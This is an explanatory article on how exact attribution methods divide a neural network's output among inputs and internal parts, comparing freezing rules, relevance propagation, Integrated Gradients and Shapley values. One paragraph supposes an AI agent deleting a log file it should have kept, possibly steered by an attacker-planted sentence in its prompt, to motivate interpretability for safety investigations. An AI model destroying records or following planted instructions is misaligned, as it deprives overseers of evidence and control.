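# When exact decompositions of a neural network's output disagree about its causes

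## Exact decompositions and the choice of what to hold fixed

An exact decomposition of a neural network's output is a list of numbers, one for each input or internal part, that add up exactly to the output. Researchers compute these lists to find out which words of a prompt, or which components inside a language model, account for something the model wrote. But the same output has many exact decompositions, and a word that gets all the credit in one may get none in another. The decompositions usually differ because researchers chose to treat different quantities in the computation as constants.

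Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on the same predictions across four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Approximation error can't explain all of the disagreement, because methods whose attributions add up exactly also disagree, even on examples small enough to work out by hand.

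### A sum and a product

In the model y = 2a + 3b, the inputs a = 4 and b = 5 give y = 23. Nobody disputes that a supplies 8 of the 23 and b supplies 15. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who work with linear models already debug them by looking at each coefficient times its feature value. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 8, and setting b to zero lowers it by 15, so each input's share also predicts the effect of removing it.

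An *attribution* gives each input or internal part a number, its share of one output. The *baseline* is the reference input that a method compares with the actual one, such as all zeros, or a black image for a network that recognizes objects. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people ordinarily assign blame. To blame a cause, people compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and a network needs a concrete input to represent that absence. *Completeness* is the axiom that the shares must add up to the output minus the baseline output. It is also called efficiency or conservation in other branches of the literature. An *exact decomposition* is an attribution whose shares add up either to this difference or to the output itself. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness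 gives meaning to the size and sign of the shares, because it ties them to a unit.

A *contribution* is a part's share in a sum that describes the computation as it ran. A *removal effect* is the original output minus the output after removing or replacing a part and recomputing the rest. *Leave-one-out* means measuring the removal effect of each input separately. In the linear model with a baseline of zero, contributions and removal effects are equal, but they can differ in other cases.

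Now let y = ab, with the same inputs, so that y = 20. Holding a at 4 gives y = 4b, which credits all 20 to b and none to a. Holding b at 5 gives y = 5a, which credits all 20 to a. *Freezing* a quantity means treating it as a constant at its value on this input, so that no credit passes through it. *Propagating* means passing credit through a quantity to whatever produced it.

| Treatment of y = ab at a = 4, b = 5 | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
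|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Freeze b | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Divide equally | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out, baseline zero | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Leave-one-out counts the output twice because removing either factor destroys all of it. The portion of an output that exists only because two or more parts are present together is an *interaction*, and against a baseline of zero the whole 20 is interaction. Another baseline shrinks the contested portion. If a and b both start at 1, the output rises from 1 to 20, a difference of 19. Raising a alone adds 3, raising b alone adds 4, and the remaining 12 needs both. (Freezing a at 4 now gives b a share of 16 and a nothing, which falls 3 short. Freezing yields an exact sum for the output itself, or against a zero baseline, but not against every baseline.)

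A complete attribution has to allocate the 12 among the inputs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that fourteen published methods, designed on quite different heuristics, can all be written as distributing the effects of single inputs and the interaction effects in proportions that vary by method.

The way a network computes the product doesn't settle the right proportion, because freezing one factor of every product gives different answers for two networks that behave identically. Instead of multiplying a by b, a network could compute ab as ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. Freezing one factor in each square at the same inputs turns this expression into 2.5a + 2b, which gives a and b 10 each.

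The axiom of *implementation invariance* rules this out by requiring that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can settle on either of two sets of parameters for the same function, depending on accidents such as the starting values, and that these accidents shouldn't affect the attributions. That seems right for a question about inputs and outputs. But someone deciding which internal component to monitor or edit is asking about the implementation, and for that purpose the axiom may be too strict.

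### What a transformer multiplies and divides

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. That vector starts the *residual stream* at its position, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can follow one layer's output forward as a separate term. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax is strongly nonlinear, so a sum that is exact for logits is not exact for probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) tries to close this gap with a different method, but many decompositions explain a logit, or the difference between two, instead.

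Attention heads copy information between positions. Each head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position it can access. A softmax converts the matches between the query and the keys into *attention weights*, which are proportions that add up to one. Each position also supplies a value vector, which carries the content, and the head's output is the weighted sum of these vectors. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. In many current models, these layers are gated, which means they compute two vectors from the same input and multiply them entry by entry, so that one scales the other. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, *normalization* divides the stream vector by a measure of its size.

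Exact decompositions can disagree about shares where one computed quantity multiplies or divides another. This happens in three places: attention weights multiply values, gates multiply content, and normalization divides a vector by its size. The rest of the network is mostly addition and multiplication by fixed weights, where the shares are as uncontroversial as in 2a + 3b.

Freezing attention goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward part. They used a thought experiment to argue that it is principled to consider where a head attends separately from what it copies. They imagined running the model once, recording the attention weights, and then running it again with the recorded weights instead of freshly computed ones. The second run gives the same output,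 but its logits are now a linear function of the tokens. On their argument, a researcher can explain the output given the weights and then explain the weights as a second task.

The second task is easy to leave undone. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a person's name because a question earlier in the prompt asked who did something. With the weights frozen, the decomposition credits the name for the head's output and gives the question no credit for directing the head's attention there. Freezing the values instead would assign credit to the queries and keys, and so to the question. But the weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, so the researcher would need another rule to trace the credit back. Freezing the weights leaves a linear computation, which probably explains much of its popularity, but this convenience has no bearing on whether the weights mattered to the answer.

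*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats weights and values alike. It scores a fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with chosen tokens masked, and both factors change between the runs. The change in a head's output then has three terms: one from the change in values, one from the change in weights, and the product of the two changes, which the method splits equally between weights and values. In the example with both inputs starting at 1, the same rule would divide the contested 12 into 6 and 6, for shares of 9 and 10. The total matches the measured difference exactly, as it would if all 12 had been assigned to either factor.

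The precedent for gates is older than the transformer work. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) studied the LSTM, a recurrent network with many products of a gate and a signal, and assigned all the credit for each product to the signal. They reasoned that the forward pass already accounts for the gate, because its value sets how large the product is and hence how much credit arrives from the layer above. Others divided the credit in half, or in proportion to the two quantities feeding the product.

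Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared these rules on a network that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They took 1,849 test sentences, deleted up to five words from each in the order a rule ranked them, and measured the network's accuracy. Giving everything to the signal did about as well as ranking words by the measured effect of blanking out each one. The equal and proportional rules did little better than deleting words at random. All of the rules conserve the total, up to a small term for numerical stability, so checking conservation would not have revealed this difference. The result doesn't show that freezing the gate is correct in general, because the test measures only how well a rule predicts the effect of deletion, and a user might want something else. The theoretical case for the rule also depends on the activation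 functions of the standard LSTM. Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for networks in which gate and signal both pass through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Holding a normalization factor fixed can hide an effect completely. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing its first entry by its length gives an output of 0.6. If the length is held fixed at 5, the first entry is credited with the full 0.6 and the second with zero. But setting the second entry to zero and recomputing the length reduces it to 3 and raises the output to 1, so the second entry had been lowering the output by 0.4.

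Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable rescaling of whatever passes through it, and note that paths through different sets of layers are then no longer easy to compare. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) also hold the divisor constant to keep the decomposition additive, and they list this among their method's limitations.

### Why an exact sum proves so little

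Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the freeze in all three places at once for several families of open models and recovered the model's output vector from a linear map with a relative error of about one part in a million. The ordinary derivative of the same network does not reproduce the output. The match holds only at the input for which Golden computed the map, so every new prompt needs a new map.

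A match this close follows from the construction, so it is not strong evidence that the map captures what the network does. A frozen quantity keeps the value it had in the original run, so no later number changes and the output stays the same. What remains is linear in the inputs, so the output is the sum of each input times its coefficient, plus a constant if the network has one. This holds for any choice of frozen quantities that leaves the remainder linear, including the choices that give y = 4b and y = 5a.

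Even a decomposition that nobody would propose can sum exactly to the output. The linear model 2a + 3b equals a(2 + 3b/a) whenever a isn't zero. If a = 4 and b = 5, the output is 23 and the bracket is 5.75. Holding the bracket fixed at that value gives a the full 23 and b nothing, even though the 3b term contributes 15. Completeness only requires the shares to sum to the output, and that single equation can't determine the thousand unknown shares in a prompt of a thousand tokens.

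In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of a language model's computation that rely on frozen attention and normalization. They construct a substitute model whose outputs on a given prompt exactly match the original's, but warn that it may still use different mechanisms. To check, they change internal quantities in both models and compare the responses.

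Choosing among exact decompositions requires a further criterion. Additional axioms can narrow the choice to one method, but different sets of axioms lead to different methods. Chen and colleagues object that when propagation rules differ, one can't say what a score means or which rule is better, and they derive their own scores from two stated assumptions about the architecture. This gives each score a definite meaning, though not one that is useful for every purpose. They concede that a component with a large contribution may not have been causally necessary.

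In safety work, decompositions are often used to predict what a model will do. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file it should have kept, and an investigator wants to know which part of a long prompt led to the deletion. A decomposition that holds the attention weights fixed may assign most of the credit to the line from which the model copied the file's name. Another, which propagates credit through the attention weights, may assign it to a sentence, perhaps planted by an attacker, that steered attention to that line. Both sum exactly to the logit of the command. An investigator who removes the file name and one who removes the other sentence are making different predictions about what the agent will do on its next run. What conditions besides exactness should a decomposition meet when someone relies on it to judge whether a model is safe?

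## Dividing the credit for a product

Computers multiply two numbers at a time, so whoever builds a network that multiplies three numbers has to decide which pair it multiplies first. The order doesn't change the output, but it can change how an exact decomposition divides the output among the factors.

Let y = x1·x2·x3, with x1 = 2, x2 = 3 and x3 = 4, so that y = 24. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to study *relevance propagation* (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score backward through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. When two values are multiplied, one common rule gives each half of the credit.

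Suppose the network computes x1·x2 = 6 first and then multiplies the 6 by x3. Working backward, we assign 12 to x3 and 12 to the intermediate result, then split the intermediate result's 12 equally between x1 and x2. The shares are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x2·x3 first, x1 receives 12 and x2 and x3 receive 6 each, so the shares are (12, 6, 6). Both sets of shares add up to 24, and both describe the same function at the same inputs.

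| Method | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Share of x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, network computes (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, network computes x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Freeze x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Average along the straight line from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out, baseline zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

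### Where the brackets enter

If the product a·b carries credit R, equal splitting gives R/2 to each factor. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use this rule in a version of relevance propagation for transformers. They prove a more general form, in which each of N factors multiplied in a single step receives R/N. If a network could multiply all three numbers in one step, each number would therefore receive 8.

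One of their derivations uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. With absent factors set to zero, the output stays at 0 until the last factor is added, then jumps to 24. Each factor is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a credit of 8.

The derivation is fine for a single step, but chaining steps causes a problem. The last step of (x1·x2)·x3 applies the rule to 6 and 4, counting the 6 as one factor even though two inputs produced it. An input that passes through d multiplications on its way to the output receives 1/2^d of the credit. If a network multiplies ten numbers from left to right, the last one gets half the credit and the first gets 1/512.

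Attention involves products of matrices, where each output entry is a sum of products. AttnLRP first divides the credit among the terms of the sum in proportion to their size, which is uncontroversial, and then halves each term's credit between its two factors. For example, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on values of 10 and 20 give 9 + 2 = 11. If the credit is also 11, the weight of 0.9 and the value of 10 get 4.5 each, and the other weight and value get 1 each. In symbols, the attention weight A_ji receives

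R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji · V_ip · R_jp / (2 · O_jp),

where V_ip is a value entry, O_jp is an output entry and R_jp is the credit that the output entry carries. (The published rule also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The 2 in the denominator brings in the dependence on bracketing, because every further multiplication halves the credit again.

Splitting the credit in proportion to the size of the factors still gives shares that depend on the bracketing, about (5.8, 8.6, 9.6) for the first and (3.4, 8.8, 11.8) for the second. Splitting in proportion to their logarithms gives (5.2, 8.3, 10.5) for both, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But a factor of 1 then gets no credit, and the shares can become very large when the product is close to 1.

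Freezing also gives a stable answer if the researcher freezes the same inputs each time. Holding x1 and x2 constant leaves y = 6·x3, whichever pair the network multiplied first. But the choice to vary x3 is arbitrary, since the arithmetic gives no reason to choose it over x1.

Arras and colleagues had two reasons to give the gate no credit in the LSTM. First, the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Second, a standard gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is zero. An expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero therefore changes only the signal and gives the gate no credit. This second argument doesn't determine how to divide credit among three plain numbers, because any of them can be zero.

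Current work on relevance propagation may make it matter more often how a product is bracketed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines propagation rules for elementary operations instead of whole modules such as an attention layer, so that a new architecture doesn't need new rules. This seems sensible, but a product of three quantities is then usually two multiplications, and if the rule for multiplication splits credit equally, the shares depend on which multiplication the programmer wrote first.

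### Why gradient times input overcounts

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. *Gradient times input* multiplies that rate by the input's value. In the example, y changes by x2·x3 = 12 for each unit of x1, so x1 gets 12 × 2 = 24. The other two inputs also get 24, for a total of 72.

The overcount is exactly threefold because the function has three factors, so doubling all the inputs multiplies the output by 2³. If a function scales with the nth power of its inputs in this way, its gradient-times-input scores add up to n times the output, by Euler's homogeneous function theorem. A linear function such as 2a + 3b has n = 1, so its scores add up to exactly the output.

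Normalization has n = 0, because doubling a vector doesn't change its normalized form. For the first entry of the normalized vector (3, 4), which is 0.6, gradient times input gives the 3 a score of 0.384 and the 4 a score of −0.384. These scores add up to zero, so the normalized quantity contributes nothing to the total, whereas the same method counts a product several times.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalization as the two components of a transformer where gradient times input fails to conserve the total. It fixed this for attention by freezing the attention weights. Freezing the values instead, or splitting the credit equally between weights and values, would also restore the total.

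*Integrated Gradients* also removes the overcount, but by averaging gradients along a straight line from the baseline, here zero, to the input. A fraction t of the way along, the inputs are 2t, 3t and 4t, and the gradient for x1 is 12t². Multiplying by x1 = 2 gives 24t². The average of t² between 0 and 1 is one third, so x1 receives a credit of 8.

Equal splitting can also be computed as gradient times input with a modified gradient, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes for AttnLRP. For a plain product, the modification is to halve the gradient at every multiplication. In (x1·x2)·x3, this halves the 24 for x3 once, to 12, and the 24 for x1 and for x2 twice, to 6 each.

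Gradient times input agrees with leave-one-out here because the output is linear in each factor separately, so the slope times the factor's value equals the effect of removing it. The agreement ends when an input appears more than once. If y = x² and x = 3, removing x lowers the output by 9, but gradient times input gives 18. Leave-one-out measures a real effect, since setting x1 to zero lowers y by 24. The total of 72 is an error only if one reads the three effects as shares of y.

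### Two networks that compute the same function

You et al. also tested whether bracketing matters in trained networks. They used linear attention, which has no softmax, so a layer can multiply its queries Q, keys K and values V as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). They built one network for each order and gave both the same weights, so both computed the same function.

The networks were around 85% accurate at classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which You and colleagues shrank to 14 by 14 pixels. The researchers then attributed the predicted digit's score to the 196 pixels. For leave-one-out, they set one pixel at a time to zero. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of attribution maps, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale.

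| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, one order | With leave-one-out, other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The correlation of 0.79 is between one method's results on two networks with identical weights and outputs. That is low for a method compared with itself, though it would be respectable between two different methods. When the network multiplies Q and K first, V receives half of the credit, and Q and K receive a quarter each. When it multiplies K and V first, Q receives half. Every pixel feeds all three matrices, so some of this difference probably cancels by the time the credit reaches the pixels, which may be why the correlation isn't lower.

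Engineers usually choose the order of multiplication for speed. With 196 positions and vectors of 32 numbers, QKᵀ has 38,416 entries and KᵀV has 1,024, so computing KᵀV first is faster. Switching to that order would change the AttnLRP explanation of every prediction, but not the predictions themselves. Freezing Q and K would avoid this, because the output is linear in V with the same coefficients in both orders.

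Integrated Gradients depends only on the function, so by definition it agrees perfectly between the networks. But its correlation with leave-one-out is −0.37, and You and colleagues conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient. It does seem insufficient if the aim is to predict removal effects. The exact correlation deserves less weight because You and colleagues rescaled each map to add up to one before correlating it, and if they did so by division, any map with a negative total had its sign reversed.

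AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out is close to zero in both orders, which suggests that bracketing is not the main reason the method fails to predict the effects of removals in these networks.

It's unclear how far the result carries over to language models. You et al. point out that standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this reordering. Their experiments on BERT, a language model, concern the attention weights instead. Other rearrangements remain possible, and some don't involve products. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) inserted an extra linear layer into an image classifier without changing its function. A version of relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions then moved most of the credit to image regions that have no connection to the class score.

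*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to score tokens, as part of a method for reducing hallucinations in models that handle more than text.

### Fourteen methods as rules for sharing

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, by Deng, Zou and colleagues, offers a general description of what these methods disagree about. It begins with a Taylor expansion of the network around the baseline. This expansion writes the output as the baseline output plus a sum of terms, each of which is a constant times powers of the inputs' distances from their baseline values. Adding up the terms that involve only input j gives its *independent effect*, ψ(j). Adding up the terms that involve exactly the inputs in a set S gives the interaction effect of that set, J(S). The attribution of input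 i is then

a_i = Σ_j w_ij · ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS · J(S),

where w_ij is the fraction of input j's independent effect that the method gives to input i, and w_iS is the fraction of the interaction in S that it gives to input i.

Against a baseline of zero, the expansion of x1·x2·x3 has a single term, the product itself. The independent effects and pairwise interactions are all zero, so the whole 24 is an interaction among three inputs, and an attribution is set by three weights, one for each input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients use a weight of ⅓ for each. Leave-one-out, listed among the fourteen methods as Occlusion-1, uses a weight of 1 for each. Equal splitting along a bracketed product isn't one of the fourteen, but it also fits the formula, with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ in the first bracketing.

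As with two factors, a different baseline leaves less interaction to divide. If all three inputs start at 1, the output rises from 1 to 24, a difference of 23. The independent effects are 1, 2 and 3. The pairs contribute 2, 3 and 6, and the full set contributes 6, so interactions account for 17 of the 23. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives final shares of 5.5, 8 and 9.5.

Researchers can measure the interactions without taking derivatives. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory computed by masking inputs and alternately adding and subtracting the outputs. With the baseline of 1, the output is 24 with nothing masked. The outputs with one input masked add up to 26, those with two masked add up to 9, and masking all three gives 1. The interaction of the full set is 24 − 26 + 9 − 1 = 6, as before. This calculation uses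 only the function and the baseline, so bracketing can affect only the weights, not the interactions.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the credit differently when the variables in a product have different powers. For the term x1²·x2·x3², Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the powers, giving two fifths to x1, one fifth to x2 and two fifths to x3. Shapley values still give a third to each. Deng and colleagues suggest that Shapley values may suit image classification better, because Integrated Gradients tends to give more credit to pixels with large values, such as white ones.

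The unification fits gradient times input less well than the other methods in the example. Deng and colleagues describe this method as keeping only the first-order independent effects. But at a baseline of zero, the first-order terms of x1·x2·x3 are all zero, while the method gives each input 24. Their proof expands at the actual input instead of at the baseline, and there each first-order term is 24. So the formula covers this method only by changing what counts as an independent effect.

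They also checked the formulas numerically for seven of the methods, keeping only first- and second-order terms and using a random perturbation of the input as the baseline. The average error was at most 0.16% on quadratic polynomials and 2.69% on a small network. This is a reasonable check of the algebra, but it gives little evidence of how well a short expansion would describe a large model with a distant baseline.

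### Do the three principles settle the shares?

Deng and colleagues go on to propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

- *Low approximation error.* The terms that the method uses should cover nearly all of the network's output.
- *No allocation to unrelated inputs.* An independent effect should go only to its own input, and an interaction only to its members.
- *Complete allocation.* The portions of each effect that the method hands out should add up to that effect.

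Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles, including Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and three versions of DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, which propagate differences from a baseline backward through the network. Leave-one-out fails the third because it gives the full interaction to every input involved. Gradient times input fails the first but passes the third, even though its scores add up to 72, because the third principle applies only to the terms that a method uses. Complete allocation in this sense is therefore weaker than completeness.

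For the three-factor product, the principles barely restrict how credit is divided. There is only one term, so any method that uses it has no approximation error. All three inputs belong to the interaction, so no input is unrelated. The only remaining constraint is that the weights must add up to one. The shares (6, 6, 12), (12, 6, 6), (0, 0, 24) and (8, 8, 8) all satisfy it, and so would (100, −76, 0). Singling out (8, 8, 8) requires a further condition, such as symmetry, under which inputs with interchangeable roles must receive equal shares.

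The principles rule out leave-one-out by requiring scores to behave like shares. Someone who wants to know how much the output changes when x1 is removed has no reason to accept that requirement, because the correct answer is 24 rather than 8. The third principle therefore mostly restates a preference for completeness. The second depends less on that preference, because it excludes a real mistake made by methods such as Deep Taylor, a variant of relevance propagation, which can credit an input for an interaction it took no part in.

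Deng and colleagues write that satisfying the principles doesn't make a method ideal, and that the right method depends on the task. They also compared the principles with infidelity, the squared error in using the attributions to predict how the output changes after a perturbation. On small digit classifiers, methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

In such a test, which method looks more faithful depends on how many inputs the tester removes at once. Setting one, two or all three factors of the product to zero lowers the output by 24 each time. The shares (8, 8, 8) predict drops of 8, 16 and 24, so they are right only when all three factors are removed. Leave-one-out scores predict drops of 24, 48 and 72, which is right only for a single factor.

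One response is to give credit to groups of inputs instead of dividing interactions among individual inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and others, 2025) argues for this approach, based on a theoretical result that no attribution to individual features can faithfully explain polynomial functions with correlated inputs. For the product, a group attribution would assign 24 to the set of all three inputs, which avoids both the brackets and the weights. But the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added input. Ten inputs have 1,023 possible groups, so for a prompt of a thousand tokens someone still has to decide which groups to consider.

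## Two exact methods, each unique under its own axioms

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on x1·x2·x3, but not on products in which one input appears more often than another. For f = x1·x2², with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients assigns x1 a third of the output, and the Shapley value assigns it half. Each method has uniqueness theorems proving that no other method satisfies a certain list of axioms. Both sets of theorems can be true because the lists differ, and because axioms with the same name sometimes mean different things.

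### A straight line and an average over orders

Write F for the function, x for the actual input and x′ for the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives input i the share

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral averages the slope along the straight line. In the example, the line is x1 = x2 = t. The slope in x1 is x2² = t², which averages 1/3. The slope in x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 2t², which averages 2/3.

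The Shapley value ignores everything between the two ends. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With n inputs, input i receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The second bracket is the change in output from switching i on. The first is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

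Two inputs can be changed in only two orders. If x1 changes first, the output stays at 0 because x2 is still 0. Changing x2 then raises the output to 1, so the shares are (0, 1). The other order gives (1, 0). The Shapley value is the average of the two, (1/2, 1/2).

Both methods are built from *path methods*. A path method picks a route from the baseline to the input and credits each input with the change in output that its own movement causes along the way:

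A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt,

where γ(t) is the position on the route at time t. For f, different routes give these shares:

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Curve with x1 = t² and x2 = t | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counterclockwise around the square, then the straight line | −2/3 | 5/3 |

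Every row adds up to 1. Routes that never backtrack can give x1 any share from 0 to 1, and routes with loops can give it shares outside that range.

### Eight axioms

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, states the axioms central to the debate. In the table, A_i(F) is input i's share, and the last two columns show whether each method satisfies the axiom on smooth functions.

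| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The shares add up to the change in output | Σ A_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of functions gets the weighted sum of their attributions | A(αF + βG) = αA(F) + βA(G) | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets nothing | If ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere, A_i(F) = 0 | Yes | Yes |
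| Symmetry | Two inputs get equal shares if swapping them never changes the function and their values and baselines match | If F(…a…b…) = F(…b…a…), x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(F) = A_j(F) | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, A(F) = A(G) | Yes | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing an input's units or zero point changes no share | A(x, x′, F) = A(Tx, Tx′, F∘T⁻¹), where T turns x_i into c·x_i + d | Yes | Yes |
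| Proportionality | If only the total of the inputs matters, shares are proportional to the inputs | If F(z) = g(Σ z_i) and x′ = 0, A_i(F) = c·x_i | Yes | No |
| Symmetric monotonicity | A steeper slope everywhere earns at least as much credit per unit of movement, even across inputs and functions | If ∂F/∂x_i ≤ ∂G/∂x_j between x′ and x, A_i(F)/(x_i − x′_i) ≤ A_j(G)/(x_j − x′_j) | Yes | No |

(Symmetric monotonicity also requires that an input which hasn't moved from its baseline get nothing.)

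Affine scale invariance means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change the explanation. Proportionality comes from dividing returns among investors. If the return is the cube of the total investment, and two people invest 1 and 2, they have 27 to divide. Under Integrated Gradients they receive 9 and 18, in proportion to their investments, and under the Shapley value they receive 10 and 17.

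Shapley proved in 1953 that completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry determine his value. Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms with the same names, but Shapley's theorem concerns v, the list of outputs for every combination of inputs switched on or off. His symmetry axiom applies whenever two inputs are interchangeable in v. For f, v is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so the inputs are interchangeable in v and must get equal shares. The symmetry axiom in the table doesn't apply, because swapping the inputs in f turns x1·x2² into x2·x1², which is a different function. Since x1·x2² and x1·x2 have the same v on this input, they also have the same Shapley values.

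This difference is easy to miss. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) assert that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry, linearity and continuity (nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions). They state symmetry for the function, not for v. On smooth functions such as f, Integrated Gradients also satisfies all five axioms, so they don't single out the Shapley value there.

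Integrated Gradients can violate continuity on functions with kinks, such as those many networks compute. For max(x1, x2) with a baseline of zero, it gives all the credit to x1 at (1.01, 1) and all of it to x2 at (1, 1.01). The Shapley value gives x1 0.51 and x2 0.50 at the first point, and x1 0.50 and x2 0.51 at the second.

### From sharing costs to explaining networks

Economists developed most of this mathematics to divide the cost of a shared facility among people who demand different amounts of it. Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to continuous quantities in 1974, and Integrated Gradients is their formula with inputs in place of demands. By 1982, economists had shown that the Aumann-Shapley formula is the only cost-sharing formula that satisfies additivity (a weaker form of linearity), dummy, scale invariance and proportionality.

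Friedman and Moulin published a list of axioms in 1999 that singles out the Shapley value instead. It drops proportionality and adds, among other axioms, *monotonicity*, which requires that if the cost never falls when a person demands more, demanding more never reduces that person's share. Integrated Gradients violates this. Let F = min(x1, 1)·x2, so that x1 has no further effect once it passes 1. At (1, 1), the output is 1 and x1 gets half of it. At (2, 1), the output is still 1, but x1 gets only a quarter, because on the straight line from (0, 0) it reaches 1 when x2 is 1/2. The Shapley value gives x1 half in both cases.

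In 2004 Friedman proved more generally that every cost-sharing method satisfying additivity and dummy is an average of path methods whose paths never backtrack.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) moved from attributing costs to attributing changes in any known function. In one example, a firm buys a good abroad and spends amount × price × exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both attribute about 8.6 of the increase to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

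Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree between all pairs of points only if the function is a sum of products in which no variable appears twice within a product, plus any functions of single variables. For functions of this kind, only one method satisfies a short list of axioms. The function x1·x2² is not of this kind because x2 is squared, so the choice of axioms matters for it.

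Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 and argued that it was unique. They first claimed, citing Friedman, that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry. They conceded that the Shapley value, an average over several paths, satisfies the same axioms, but set it aside as too computationally demanding.

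*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demands rise and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, and its attributions can have either sign, so the four axioms don't exclude routes with loops. The looping route in the earlier table satisfies all four axioms and gives x1 a share of −2/3. No average of routes without backtracking can give x1 a negative share here, because raising x1 never lowers x1·x2².

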